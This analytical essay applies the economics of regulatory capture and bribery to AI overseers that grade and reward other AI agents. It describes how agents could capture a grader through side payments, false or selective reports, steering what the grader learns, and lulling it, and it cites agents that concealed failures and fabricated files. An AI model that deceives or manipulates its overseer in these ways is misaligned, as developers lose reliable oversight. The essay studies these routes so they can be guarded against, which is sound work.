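# Can AI Agents Capture the AI Overseers That Reward Them?

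## What it means for an AI overseer to be captured

Economists and political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when a public agency drifts into serving the industry it regulates. A similar problem can arise among AI systems, because developers now use AI models to grade, reward and correct other AI models. A model whose reward depends on a grader can increase that reward by doing better work or by influencing the grader.

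Overseer capture involves three parties. The principal is the person or organisation whose goals the arrangement should serve. The overseer, an AI system or a human, watches the agents for the principal and sets or triggers their rewards and penalties. The overseen agents are the systems whose reward depends on those decisions. Economists use much the same structure to study human regulators. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) explained influence over regulators with a three-tier hierarchy of, roughly, a legislature, an agency, and a firm that knows things about its business that the agency does not. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies the structure to AI, with a human principal, a weak AI monitor, and a stronger AI agent whose rewards or permissions the monitor shapes.

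Suppose a company wants reliable answers from its sales data and gives the job to three AI workers. A Planner proposes the steps of the analysis, a Database agent writes the queries, and an Analyst interprets the results. (*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses these three roles to study how to divide a finite pool of credit.) After each job, an AI manager reads the record and divides 100 points among the workers. The company is the principal, the manager is the overseer, and the workers are the overseen agents.

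The points matter because of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it observes, and in a language model the policy is usually the neural network itself. A reward is a number that scores what the system did, and training adjusts the policy to earn more of it. Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, write the goal as maximising

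$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs that policy $\pi$ produces. When several agents share one result, each needs a training signal of its own. With $c_{i,t}$ as the credit that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, the direction in which training moves the agent's policy is

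$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t c_{i,t}\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})\right].$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the action, $o_{i,t}$ is what the agent observed, and the term beginning with $\nabla$ is the change to the policy's adjustable numbers that most quickly makes that action more likely. The more credit follows an action, the more likely training makes it. The expression has no term for how the agent earned the credit. If the Analyst earns 40 points by misleading the manager, training makes misleading more likely, just as it would have done for careful work.

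### Where AI systems already oversee other AI systems

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, describes AI grading in the training of a large commercial model. Simple programs and test cases can score tasks with checkable answers. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced the usual separate reward model, which needs a lot of human labelling, with a language model that grades outputs using rubrics. This grader is the same network that DeepSeek is training to do the tasks, so the overseer and the agent it oversees share one set of weights. Reinforcement learning improves the network's judging along with its other skills.

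A rubric is a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic reward as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$. Here $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the grader's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

Other systems come closer to the manager in the example. In LangMARL, a central language model reads the complete record of an episode and writes a separate assessment of each agent's contribution. Further language-model steps use those assessments to revise each agent's written instructions, which serve as its "policy". Yao and colleagues report that LangMARL scored higher than all seven rival methods on every task they compared, from coding problems to a cooperative cooking game, which gives developers a reason to adopt central critics. *From Reasoning to Agentic*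 (2026), a survey of credit assignment, covers a similar method, LLM-MCA, as well as QLLM, in which a language model writes the formula for dividing credit. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model's rankings to train a separate reward function for each member of a team.

An overseer can also direct work without setting rewards. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) pairs an expensive manager model, which plans and reviews, with a cheap worker model that edits the code. On a benchmark of software repairs, a strong manager with a weak worker solved 62% of the tasks, compared with 60% for a strong model alone. A weak manager with a weak worker solved 42%, slightly less than the 44% the weak model solved alone.

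### Capture and its neighbours

The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition proposed by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School. Regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This definition excludes a single bad ruling and a friendly policy that the industry did nothing to bring about.

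The definition of capture needs little change for AI overseers. An overseer is captured when influence from the agents it oversees causes a lasting shift in its decisions, towards those agents' interests and away from the principal's. Intent, however, is hard to apply to AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that it is hard to ascribe an intent to collude to a basic trading algorithm. The same is true of a worker agent that training has nudged into flattering its manager. Influence is easier to establish, since one can vary the worker's behaviour and see whether the manager's decisions change.

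Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the public interest is hard to define and suggests looking for it in the statutes legislators have passed. In the example, the company's written instructions to its manager can serve the same purpose. Carpenter also treats capture as ranging from weak to strong. The manager is weakly captured if it gives the Analyst three points too many on every job, and strongly captured if it approves whatever the Analyst submits.

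Capture differs from similar failures in that a captured manager awards different points for work of the same quality. Suppose the manager's rubric awards points for each completed query, and the Database agent starts splitting one query into ten. This is rule gaming, because the agent has changed its work while the manager still awards points as it did on the first day. Shan and Shao interpret such exploitation as overfitting to one brittle version of the criteria. A better rubric may cure it, but does much less against a captured manager, because the manager is the one who applies the rubric.

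Honest error can look like capture, since it can also favour the same worker for months. A manager that misreads long queries will under-reward the Database agent from the start, even though no one has influenced it. *Selection as Power* (2026) warns that when the evaluator is imperfect, learning may amplify its mistakes and concentrate decisions around agents it misjudges. Overseer bias, a gap between the outcomes that the overseer and the principal prefer, also exists before any worker acts. Workers may discover an error and exploit it, which is rule gaming, or feed the manager material that enlarges it, which is capture.

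Agents can also collude with each other without trying to influence the overseer. If all three workers halve their effort, the manager still divides 100 points by relative merit, so each worker gets its usual share for less work. Hammond and colleagues give a market example with no overseer. After German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, a sign that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices high. Their definition of AI collusion, unwanted cooperation between AI systems, also covers a bargain between a worker and an AI manager. Such a bargain is capture as well if it lastingly distorts the manager's decisions.

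### Four routes of influence

Overseen agents can shift an overseer's decisions in four ways:

- Side payments: the Analyst hands the manager something of value after every job on which the manager ranks it first.
- Selective or false information: the Analyst reports the three checks that passed and omits the one that failed.
- Steering what a learning overseer learns: the workers slow down whenever the manager tries a smaller bonus, until it learns that only large bonuses get results.
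- Lulling: the Planner submits forty sound plans, the manager stops reading them closely, and the forty-first is careless.

Human regulators face some of the same pressures. Economic work on capture ranges from George Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit to models of particular channels. Dal Bó lists revolving doors, informational lobbying and coercive pressure among these channels. When an official later takes a job in the industry through a revolving door, the job can work as a delayed side payment. Informational lobbying fits the second route. Under coercion, the overseer gives way to avoid a loss instead of to receive a payment.

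There is already evidence that AI agents give false information to those above them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites work on "agentic upward deception", in which agents concealed failures by presenting unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files. Hammond and colleagues also report language models acting against an AI overseer without being instructed to.

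The sources explain how steering and lulling could happen more than they measure either. Some developers update a grader's criteria using outputs from the model it grades, and Shan and Shao warn that this could create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a loop that starts when a tired human overseer quickly approves fluent plans. If developers count those approvals as success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which discourage scrutiny further. An AI manager with a limited budget for checking also has to ration its attention, even though it does not get tired.

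### What counts as a payment to an AI

A bribe must be worth something to whoever takes it, but an AI need not have feelings to "want" a payment. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on how AI agents might respond to human override, relies only on goal-directedness, meaning that the system behaves roughly as if it were maximising some objective, whether designers specified that objective or training produced it. A payment can then matter to an overseer in two ways.

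An agent can capture its overseer by raising the overseer's training reward. Suppose the company also trains the manager, and rewards it partly for the satisfaction scores that workers file after each job. If an Analyst files a top score whenever it receives at least 40 points, the manager's reward rises on exactly those occasions. Training then makes the manager more likely to give the Analyst a generous share of the points, even if neither system represents this as a bargain.

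A payment can also serve an objective stated in the overseer's prompt. Experimenters can offer a bribe to a language model whose weights never change by defining a currency in the prompt and instructing the model to accumulate it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) shows how much such a detail can matter. In its games, a manager model sees what every player contributes and has 10 units to spend on rewards and another 10 on punishments, with each unit spent having three units of effect. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds. With a salary, four more models did too, while GPT-4o offered none with or without one.

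Claude and Qwen offered deals even when the prompt stated no salary. They may have been pursuing some other goal in the prompt, or imitating how people bargain in their training texts. The counts also measure only offers, not favours granted.

What the workers can offer an overseer depends on what the overseer is rewarded for. If the company rewards its manager only for agreement with later human audits, the workers have much less to offer the manager, though they can still mislead it.

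### Telling trust from capture

An overseer that checks less may have been captured, or it may have good reason to be confident. Clark proposes a causal test to distinguish the two. He writes about human overseers and their power to veto an AI's goal, but the test applies equally well to an AI manager.

The Analyst's policy produces its conduct, which shapes what the manager observes. That observation informs the manager's decision, which affects the Analyst's reward. The policy may also affect the observation directly, so that the Analyst changes what the manager sees without changing its own conduct. A simpler criterion in the causal literature is too coarse. It detects an incentive to control the observation whenever a path runs from the policy through the observation to the reward, but an honest Analyst also affects what the manager sees, by working well.

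Clark therefore cuts the path that runs through conduct. If the Analyst would still profit from influencing the observation, Clark calls this capture. It is trust if the Analyst's best available policy would earn just as much when the observation is forced to be accurate.

Suppose the Analyst averages 40 points a job and the manager has stopped rerunning the Analyst's calculations. The company replaces the Analyst's own summaries with a complete log that the Analyst cannot edit, then lets it retrain with the log in place. If the Analyst can still earn 40 points a job, the manager's confidence was based on accurate observation of good conduct. If the most it can now earn is 25, control over the summaries was worth 15 points a job.

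This form of the test catches false information but misses a side payment, because a bribed manager may see the work accurately and still overpay for it. Clark's broader statement covers control over the overseer's decision as well as its information, so the natural fix is to add an arrow from the Analyst's policy directly to the manager's decision, block it, and again check whether the Analyst loses.

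Whether lulling counts as capture depends on when one applies the test. The Planner's first forty plans were good and the manager saw them accurately, so the manager's confidence at that point is trust. The forty-first plan is rewarded only because the manager is no longer looking, and the Planner would lose points if the manager saw it accurately. Nothing in the first forty rounds shows whether the Planner will stay careful.

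Steering is even harder to classify. When the workers slow down after a small bonus, the manager correctly observes that they have slowed down. The workers influence the manager only through their conduct, so by the diagram alone the result is trust, even though the manager has come to believe something false about what the workers would do for less. Clark's verbal criterion handles this case better because it requires the overseer to keep an undegraded view of the agent. For the diagram to match that criterion, the observation would have to include what the workers are able to do, which no log of their actions contains.

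Clark also acknowledges that the manager cannot run the test on itself, because trust and capture look the same to the overseer. In the example, the company has to run it. Clark adds that the test assumes the overseer can evaluate what it sees. Once the manager can no longer understand the Analyst's methods, it cannot learn from an accurate log, and any relaxation of scrutiny counts as capture, even if the Analyst is honest.

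The diagram also leaves open whether a channel of influence exists and whether using it pays. For the latter Clark has a separate calculation, in which an attempt at influence yields a net gain of

$$R = q\Delta - c - p(d' - d).$$

Here $d$ is what the agent expects to lose to the overseer's interventions if it complies, $\Delta$ is the part of that loss it recovers if the attempt succeeds, and $q$ is the chance of success. The agent loses $c$ by making the attempt, and there is a chance $p$ that the attempt provokes an intervention in which it loses $d'$ instead of $d$. Because $\Delta$ cannot exceed $d$, an agent that the overseer rarely corrects has little to gain. Suppose the Analyst expects to lose 12 points a job to corrections and has an even chance of recovering 10 of them. It loses 2 points by making the attempt and has a one-in-ten risk of losing 32 points to the overseer instead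 of 12. Its net gain is $5 - 2 - 2 = 1$ point. If that risk doubles, the gain becomes a loss of 1 point.

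## How regulated firms come to influence their regulators

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that, as a rule, the regulated industry acquires regulation and benefits most from it. Economists had long explained regulation as a public remedy for monopoly, pollution and other market failures. Stigler started instead from what a government can do for an industry and who would work to obtain it.

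### Why small groups with large stakes win

A government can tax, forbid and compel, which no private firm can do. Stigler thought an industry would want four things from those powers: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products or in favour of complementary ones, and price controls. New firms will enter an industry to share a cash subsidy, which makes cash less attractive than it looks. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. Limits on entry keep the gains among existing firms. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

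An elected government may agree to rules that favor firms, even though consumers have far more votes, because each firm has much more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule costs ten million consumers $2 a year each and gives the money to ten firms. Each firm gains $2 million a year, which is enough to pay for lobbyists, while a consumer has little reason to spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $2.

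Stigler argued that elections make the imbalance worse because people vote rarely and on many issues at once. A traveller chooses between rail and air with every ticket, but cannot vote on each transport subsidy. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more obliging, while the people who would have paid for those favours hardly notice. Industries also have trouble organising, since a firm that contributes nothing to a campaign still enjoys the results. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries overcome this free-rider problem more easily.

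His main evidence came from truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every American state had them, and the railways, which were losing freight to trucks, had a reason to want them low. Trucks competed best over short distances, so Stigler expected stricter limits where rail journeys were short. He also expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads could bear the weight. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states he estimated

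$$W = 12.28 + 0.0336F + 0.0287H + 0.2641S,$$

where $W$ is the weight limit in thousands of pounds, $F$ is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, $H$ is the average rail haul in miles, and $S$ is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. A state whose average haul was 100 miles longer thus allowed about 2,900 pounds more. The three variables accounted for half the variation between states. Texas and Louisiana left less to inference: they allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

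The pattern fits Stigler's theory but doesn't rule out others, since a government that cared only about its highways would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. For six-wheel trucks, the same variables explained only a quarter of the variation, and the estimated effect of road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

In his second test, Stigler examined whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger and more concentrated in cities. Across 11 occupations, nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He conceded that the results were not robust. ProMarket calls his statistics the most basic kind of regression and his two brief case studies a thin basis for a general theory of regulation.

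Stigler drew a practical lesson that does not depend on the regressions. He thought it was useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated the railways. He argued that reformers should instead change the commission's political support and reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the railways.

### Regulators who balance several groups

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into equations and found that even a friendly regulator would not give an industry everything it wanted. Of $N$ voters, $n$ benefit from a regulation and the rest pay for it. The regulator seeks the largest possible majority,

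$$M = n f - (N-n)h,$$

where $f$ is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator and $h$ is the net probability that someone who pays opposes it. A higher regulated price raises both. The regulator stops where a further transfer would lose as much support as it gained.

A cartel would keep raising the price until another cent brought in no more profit. Near that point, another cent adds almost no profit but still angers customers, so a regulator who needs votes sets a lower price. Peltzman then allowed the regulator to treat members of the same group differently. Customers who react strongly to a price rise may get a subsidised price at other customers' expense, and some producers may lose while the rest gain. Regulation then no longer serves any single economic interest.

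Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's retrospective judgment that capture theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but does not easily explain the "social regulation" that was spreading when Stigler wrote, especially environmental rules. ProMarket reports that Peltzman also concedes that Stigler's theory leaves out public-interest campaigners, although groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club influence environmental regulation.

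### Paying an agency to find nothing

Stigler and Peltzman wrote mostly about politicians who trade favours for support. They left open why a legislature that wanted honest regulation could not simply order an agency to provide it. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* offered the answer that a supervisor who discovers information about an agent can take a payment to conceal it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991) applied this idea to the regulation of monopolies.

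Laffont and Tirole's model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its technology is low-cost or high-cost. Congress sees what the firm spends and produces, but cannot tell whether low costs come from good technology or hard work. The agency investigates, and with some probability it obtains proof of the firm's technology. The model assumes that this proof is hard evidence, which the agency can reveal or hide but cannot forge. The firm knows what the agency has found and can offer the agency a side payment before it reports to Congress.

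An example with invented numbers illustrates what the firm has to lose. Suppose a high-cost firm starts with a unit cost 2 higher than a low-cost firm's, each unit of effort cuts unit cost by 1, and an effort of $e$ costs the firm's managers $e^2/2$. Congress wants 6 units of effort from a high-cost firm and pays it 18 to cover the cost of that effort. A low-cost firm can reach the same unit cost with 4 units of effort, which cost it only 8, so it would keep the other 10 if it posed as a high-cost firm.

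Economists call such a gain from private information a rent. In general it equals

$$\Phi(e) = \psi(e) - \psi(e-\Delta),$$

where $\psi(e)$ is the cost of effort to the managers, $e$ is the effort that Congress asks of a high-cost firm, and $\Delta$ is the cost gap between the two technologies. Without proof, Congress has to leave a low-cost firm this rent, or the firm will pose as high-cost. With proof, Congress can pay the firm exactly what its effort costs, and the rent falls to zero. Hiding the proof is therefore worth $D = \Phi(e) = 10$ to a low-cost firm. A high-cost firm earns no rent either way, so it has no reason to bribe anyone.

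Bribery wastes some of what the firm spends, because it brings legal risks and an official may value an expensive dinner at less than its price. Laffont and Tirole assume that giving the agency one dollar's worth of benefit costs the firm $1 + \lambda_f$ dollars, so the agency receives a fraction $k = 1/(1+\lambda_f)$ of each dollar spent.

The condition for preventing a bribe follows in three steps:

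- The firm will spend at most $D$ to keep the proof hidden.
- The agency can therefore receive at most $kD$ for its silence.
- If reporting the proof earns the agency $r$ more than reporting nothing, silence costs it $r$. No bribe can leave both sides better off as long as

$$r \ge kD.$$

An arrangement that meets this condition is collusion-proof. With $D = 10$ and $k = 0.6$, a truthful report must earn the agency at least 6. If it earns only 5, the firm can spend 9 on a bribe, of which the agency receives 5.4, leaving the firm 1 better off and the agency 0.4 better off. If a truthful report earns 6, the firm would have to spend more than 10 to persuade the agency to stay silent, which is more than the firm gains from that silence.

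Laffont and Tirole prove that when information comes as hard evidence, Congress loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof arrangements, because it could itself pay the agency the value of any bribe with less waste. When information is "soft", meaning nobody can prove it to Congress, they find cases in which the best available arrangement lets one group's bribes offset another's.

No bribes take place in the hard-evidence model, but the possibility of bribery changes the rules. Laffont and Tirole call visible attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg" and argue that the precautions against capture cause the greater loss. For example, a legislature may have adopted a clumsy pricing rule because a more flexible one would have given firms more reason to bribe the regulator.

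### Paying for reports and lowering the stakes

The condition $r \ge kD$ suggests two remedies. The first is for Congress to raise $r$ by paying the agency for evidence. In the example, Congress pays a premium of 6 when the agency proves that the firm has low costs, and saves the rent of 10 it would otherwise have left with the firm. A higher flat salary would not help, since the agency would keep it whether or not it reported.

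Congress can also reduce $D$. If it asks a high-cost firm for 4 units of effort instead of 6, Congress pays the firm 8 for that effort. A low-cost firm posing as high-cost needs only 2 units, which cost it 2, so its rent falls from 10 to 6 and the premium falls from 6 to 3.6. But a high-cost firm's unit cost is then 2 higher whenever the agency finds nothing. Laffont and Tirole call this a low-powered incentive scheme. It is closer to a cost-plus contract, under which the government covers whatever the firm spends and the firm gains little by cutting costs.

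In their model, Congress uses both remedies. It pays for reports, and it weakens the firm's incentives so that the reports cost less. Because of the weaker incentives, a low-cost firm earns a smaller rent than it would if it could not bribe anyone.

The same trade-off arises for the AI manager that divides points among a Planner, a Database agent and an Analyst. Suppose the Analyst loses 10 points when the manager reports one of its errors, and the manager receives 60% of the value of any favour the Analyst does for it. The Analyst would offer favours worth up to 10 points to keep an error hidden, and the manager would gain at most 6 from them, so the company could match that gain by rewarding the manager with 6 points per proven error. If the company halved the Analyst's penalty, 3 points would be enough, but the Analyst would have less reason to avoid errors.

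These premiums are large enough only if the agency has already looked. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cases in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. Suppose looking costs the manager 0.5 and has a one-in-four chance of turning up an error that would cost the Analyst 10. The Analyst would give up to 2.5 to avoid the inspection, of which 1.5 would reach the manager. With a premium of 6, the manager expects only $0.25 \times 6 - 0.5 = 1$ from looking, so it takes the deal. In general, if looking costs $c$ and finds damaging evidence with probability $p$, the premium has to satisfy

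$$r \ge kD + c/p,$$

which here means at least 8. The extra term is small when evidence is cheap and easy to find. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise conclude that a principal can ignore advance collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. The next economic problem, how to pay an enforcer who has already detected a violation and can take a bribe to drop it, has a literature of its own.

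Laffont and Tirole also found that a group's influence depends on what it wants the agency to do. In their model, an agency can only hide evidence from Congress, so only groups that gain from Congress's ignorance have a reason to bribe the agency. Output is lower when Congress does not know the firm's technology. Consumers who want high output therefore have no reason to offer a bribe. Local residents who suffer from a factory's pollution want less output, so they, like the firm, would pay the agency to hide evidence.

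To weaken that temptation, Congress narrows the gap between output with and without the agency's evidence by allowing more production when it has no evidence. Higher production makes cost savings more valuable, so Congress also asks a high-cost firm for more effort, which increases the rent of a low-cost firm. Better-organised residents can therefore make the polluting firm richer, at least when Congress has to keep it open. Peltzman's regulator balances competing groups against each other, but here two groups with opposite aims both press for evidence to be hidden because both benefit from it.

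### Influence without payment

Laffont and Tirole treat the agency's chance of finding evidence as fixed, perhaps by its investigation budget. But an agency may depend on the firm for test results, accounts and expert explanations, which lets the firm influence what the agency learns. Suppose a low-cost firm's rent is 10 and the agency normally finds proof half the time, so the firm expects to keep 5. If the firm can reduce that chance to one in ten by supplying confusing records, it expects to keep 9, a gain of 4 without paying anyone.

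A premium for reports does not stop such information capture, because an agency that has found nothing has nothing to report. A larger premium could make the agency search harder, but only if it can find something without the firm's help. The legislature would do better to pay for independent measurements or staff who can interpret the firm's records. Laffont and Tirole note that the agency can influence Congress in the same way, since Congress often sees only the agency's official account of its work.

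Laffont and Tirole also mention personal relationships and an industry's willingness to spare an agency public criticism as sources of influence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses what contributor James Kwak calls cultural capture. Through repeated contact, regulators may come to think like the people they regulate and find it hard to imagine another approach, and they may not notice the change. A collusion-proof salary offers little protection, because these officials believe that their decisions serve the public.

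In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision, and that the older it became, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things".

### What counts as proof of capture

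Scholars have often cited Olney's letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen. They argue that people infer capture far too readily, often from a motive or from the fact that an industry benefited.

They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
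- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended the change and acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it fails this test. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that the method is close to tautological, because every regulation redistributes income and so anyone who looks for winners will always find some.

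The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to workplace limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the limits survived. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to meeting their standard for capture, but even there, no firm proof exists that the airlines' actions caused the board's policy.

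Soon after Stigler's article, Posner (1974) argued in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising available, but that both the theory and the research behind it had significant weaknesses. Formal models have not supplied the missing evidence. Carpenter and Moss note that Laffont and Tirole's later book on regulation contains no empirical test of its capture theory. The inequality $r \ge kD$ follows from the theory's assumptions and does not measure how often agencies stay silent in exchange for favors from firms.

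Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will cause them to miss some real cases of capture. They count a shared outlook as capture only if firms deliberately cultivated it for private gain and the public suffered. They think overdiagnosis is the more common error, and they object that casual claims of capture often come with demands to abolish the regulation. They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when influence reduces the regulation's benefits but still leaves the public better off than it would be without the regulation. They suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread, and it calls for repairing the regulation rather than abolishing it.

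Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it describes recent concerns better than Stigler's barriers to entry do. It is also the more natural concern with an AI overseer, because the agents it oversees would usually prefer fewer corrections.

### What carries over to AI agents

The core of Laffont and Tirole's model does not depend on human psychology. An AI overseer may hold evidence that its principal lacks, and an agent's reward may depend on whether the overseer reveals it. The stake $D$ is the difference in the agent's reward between when the overseer reveals the evidence and when it does not, which developers can often measure directly.

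Developers can also test for influence by experiment, which Carpenter and Moss observe is seldom possible for researchers who study regulation. One exception is a randomised comparison of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but it required a large field experiment.

Organising costs may largely disappear. Suppose one worker loses 4 points by trying to influence the manager, and each of ten workers, including that one, gains 1 point as a result. A worker trained on its own reward would lose 3 points overall by making the attempt. If all ten run on the same policy and training rewards their total, the attempt raises that total by 6 points. Stigler's free-rider problem would therefore protect the manager only in the first case. In the second, the workers could influence the manager without any of them proposing a plan to another.

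In Laffont and Tirole's model, a bribe costs the firm at least as much as the agency receives. A worker, however, may lose nothing by giving a high satisfaction score that raises the manager's reward by 5. The worker will then offer a high score in exchange for any gain, so reducing $D$ from 10 to 1 does not help. The company has to give the manager a reward of at least 5 for an honest report or, more simply, stop rewarding it for satisfaction scores. Stopping those rewards is close to Stigler's advice about commissioners.

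An AI overseer has no later career in the industry, so a promise of future employment would not influence it unless its training or prompt gave it a reason to care. Similar leniency could still arise if developers choose which version of an overseer to keep partly by how smoothly the agents it oversees work with it. Developers would then keep lenient versions more often, even if no version was trying to stay in use.

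The assumption that evidence is hard, meaning that it cannot be fabricated, is less safe. A log of a failed software test resembles the proof in the model if neither the agent nor the overseer can edit it, but a language model's opinion that an argument is misleading does not. If the company pays its manager a premium for each reported fault to prevent bribery, and the manager can invent faults, the premium also rewards false accusations.

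An AI overseer's threats may also be more credible. Laffont and Tirole considered whether an agency could extort money by threatening to hide evidence that would help someone. They concluded that the agency would normally report the evidence anyway, because reporting paid better. The exception was a supervisor known for carrying out its threats, and they thought such a reputation might develop where one supervisor monitors many subordinates. A single AI model could supervise thousands of agents, and those agents could learn from one another how it responds when they refuse its demands.

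The model also assumes that the firm and the agency can make a binding secret agreement and calculate exactly what it is worth. AI agents may have no way to enforce a deal, though repeated dealings or joint training could have the same effect if favours keep leading to higher rewards. The inequality therefore identifies when a side payment would benefit both sides, but whether agents discover such an arrangement depends on how they learn and how often they happen to try it.

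## Paying enforcers so that bribes do not pay

A fine deters people only if they expect to pay it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. On his account, people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. If an offence brings in $Y$, the chance of conviction is $p$ and the punishment costs the offender $f$, the offender's expected utility is

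$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ measures how much the offender values each amount of money. For someone who cares only about averages this simplifies to $Y - pf$, so punishment deters an offence when $pf$ exceeds the gain.

Suppose a factory saves 10 by dumping its waste in a river. An inspector detects half of all dumping, and the fine is 40. The factory expects to pay $0.5 \times 40 = 20$ to save 10, so it does not dump.

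Becker pointed out that detection uses police and court time, while a fine mostly transfers money. A government could detect a quarter of all dumping instead of half, double the fine to 80, and deter the same factory at less expense. Replacing detection with larger fines works less well on people who like risk, because they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker thought the evidence on serious crime in the United States showed this pattern.

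### How a bribe weakens the fine

Becker's calculation takes for granted that the inspector reports the dumping. Once the inspector has found it, though, the factory would pay anything up to 40 to prevent a report. An inspector who earns a reward $r$ for reporting would accept anything above $r$. That leaves $40 - r$ for the two of them to share. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, assume that the parties divide this surplus according to their bargaining power. If they split it equally, the bribe is

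$$b = r + \frac{40-r}{2} = \frac{40+r}{2}.$$

| Reward for reporting | What the factory pays when the inspector finds dumping | Expected cost of dumping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a bribe of 20 | 10 |
| 20 | a bribe of 30 | 15 |
| 40 | the fine of 40 | 20 |

With no reward, dumping costs the factory 10 on average, the same amount it saves, so the fine no longer deters it. A reward of 20 raises the cost to 15 and the factory stops dumping, although it would still pay a bribe if it did dump. With a reward of 40, no bribe is worth paying. This reward meets the condition $r \ge kD$ from Laffont and Tirole's three-tier model, with a stake $D$ of 40 and no loss in transferring the money ($k = 1$).

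Restoring deterrence therefore takes a smaller reward than ending bribery. A reward just above 16 deters a factory that saves 14 by dumping, and only a factory that saves nearly 20 requires a reward close to 40.

Penalties for bribery reduce the necessary reward. Suppose investigators uncover one bribe in ten, reverse the payment and fine each party 40. Every bribe then carries 8 in expected fines, and a reward of 32 is enough to end bribery. Polinsky and Shavell's general condition is

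$$r \ge f - q(f_O + f_E),$$

where $q$ is the chance that investigators discover the bribe, and $f_O$ and $f_E$ are the fines on the offender and the enforcer. The fines help even if bribery continues. With no reward at all, they raise the expected cost of dumping from 10 to 12, because the factory risks a fine of its own and also has to compensate the inspector for part of the inspector's risk.

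A government could also double the fine for dumping to 80, which would raise the bribe to 40 and the expected cost back to 20. Polinsky and Shavell note that this is impossible if the fine already takes everything the offender owns. Becker's approach of rare checks and heavy fines also makes bribery more expensive to prevent. If the inspector detects a quarter of all dumping and the fine is 80, each bribe is worth 40 instead of 20, and preventing it takes a reward of 80.

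### A job too valuable to lose

Becker and George Stigler proposed two remedies for the enforcer's side of the problem in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). One is to give enforcers a share of what violators pay, which works like the reward $r$. *The Private Enforcement of Law* replied that private enforcement is clearly better than public enforcement in a narrower range of cases than Becker and Stigler believed.

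Their other remedy is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, check their conduct, and dismiss those who take bribes. Let $R$ be the inspector's rent, which is how much more the job is worth over the rest of the inspector's career than the next best alternative. An inspector who accepts a bribe of 20 with a 10% chance of exposure gains 20 and expects to lose $0.1R$, so the inspector will refuse if $R$ is above 200.

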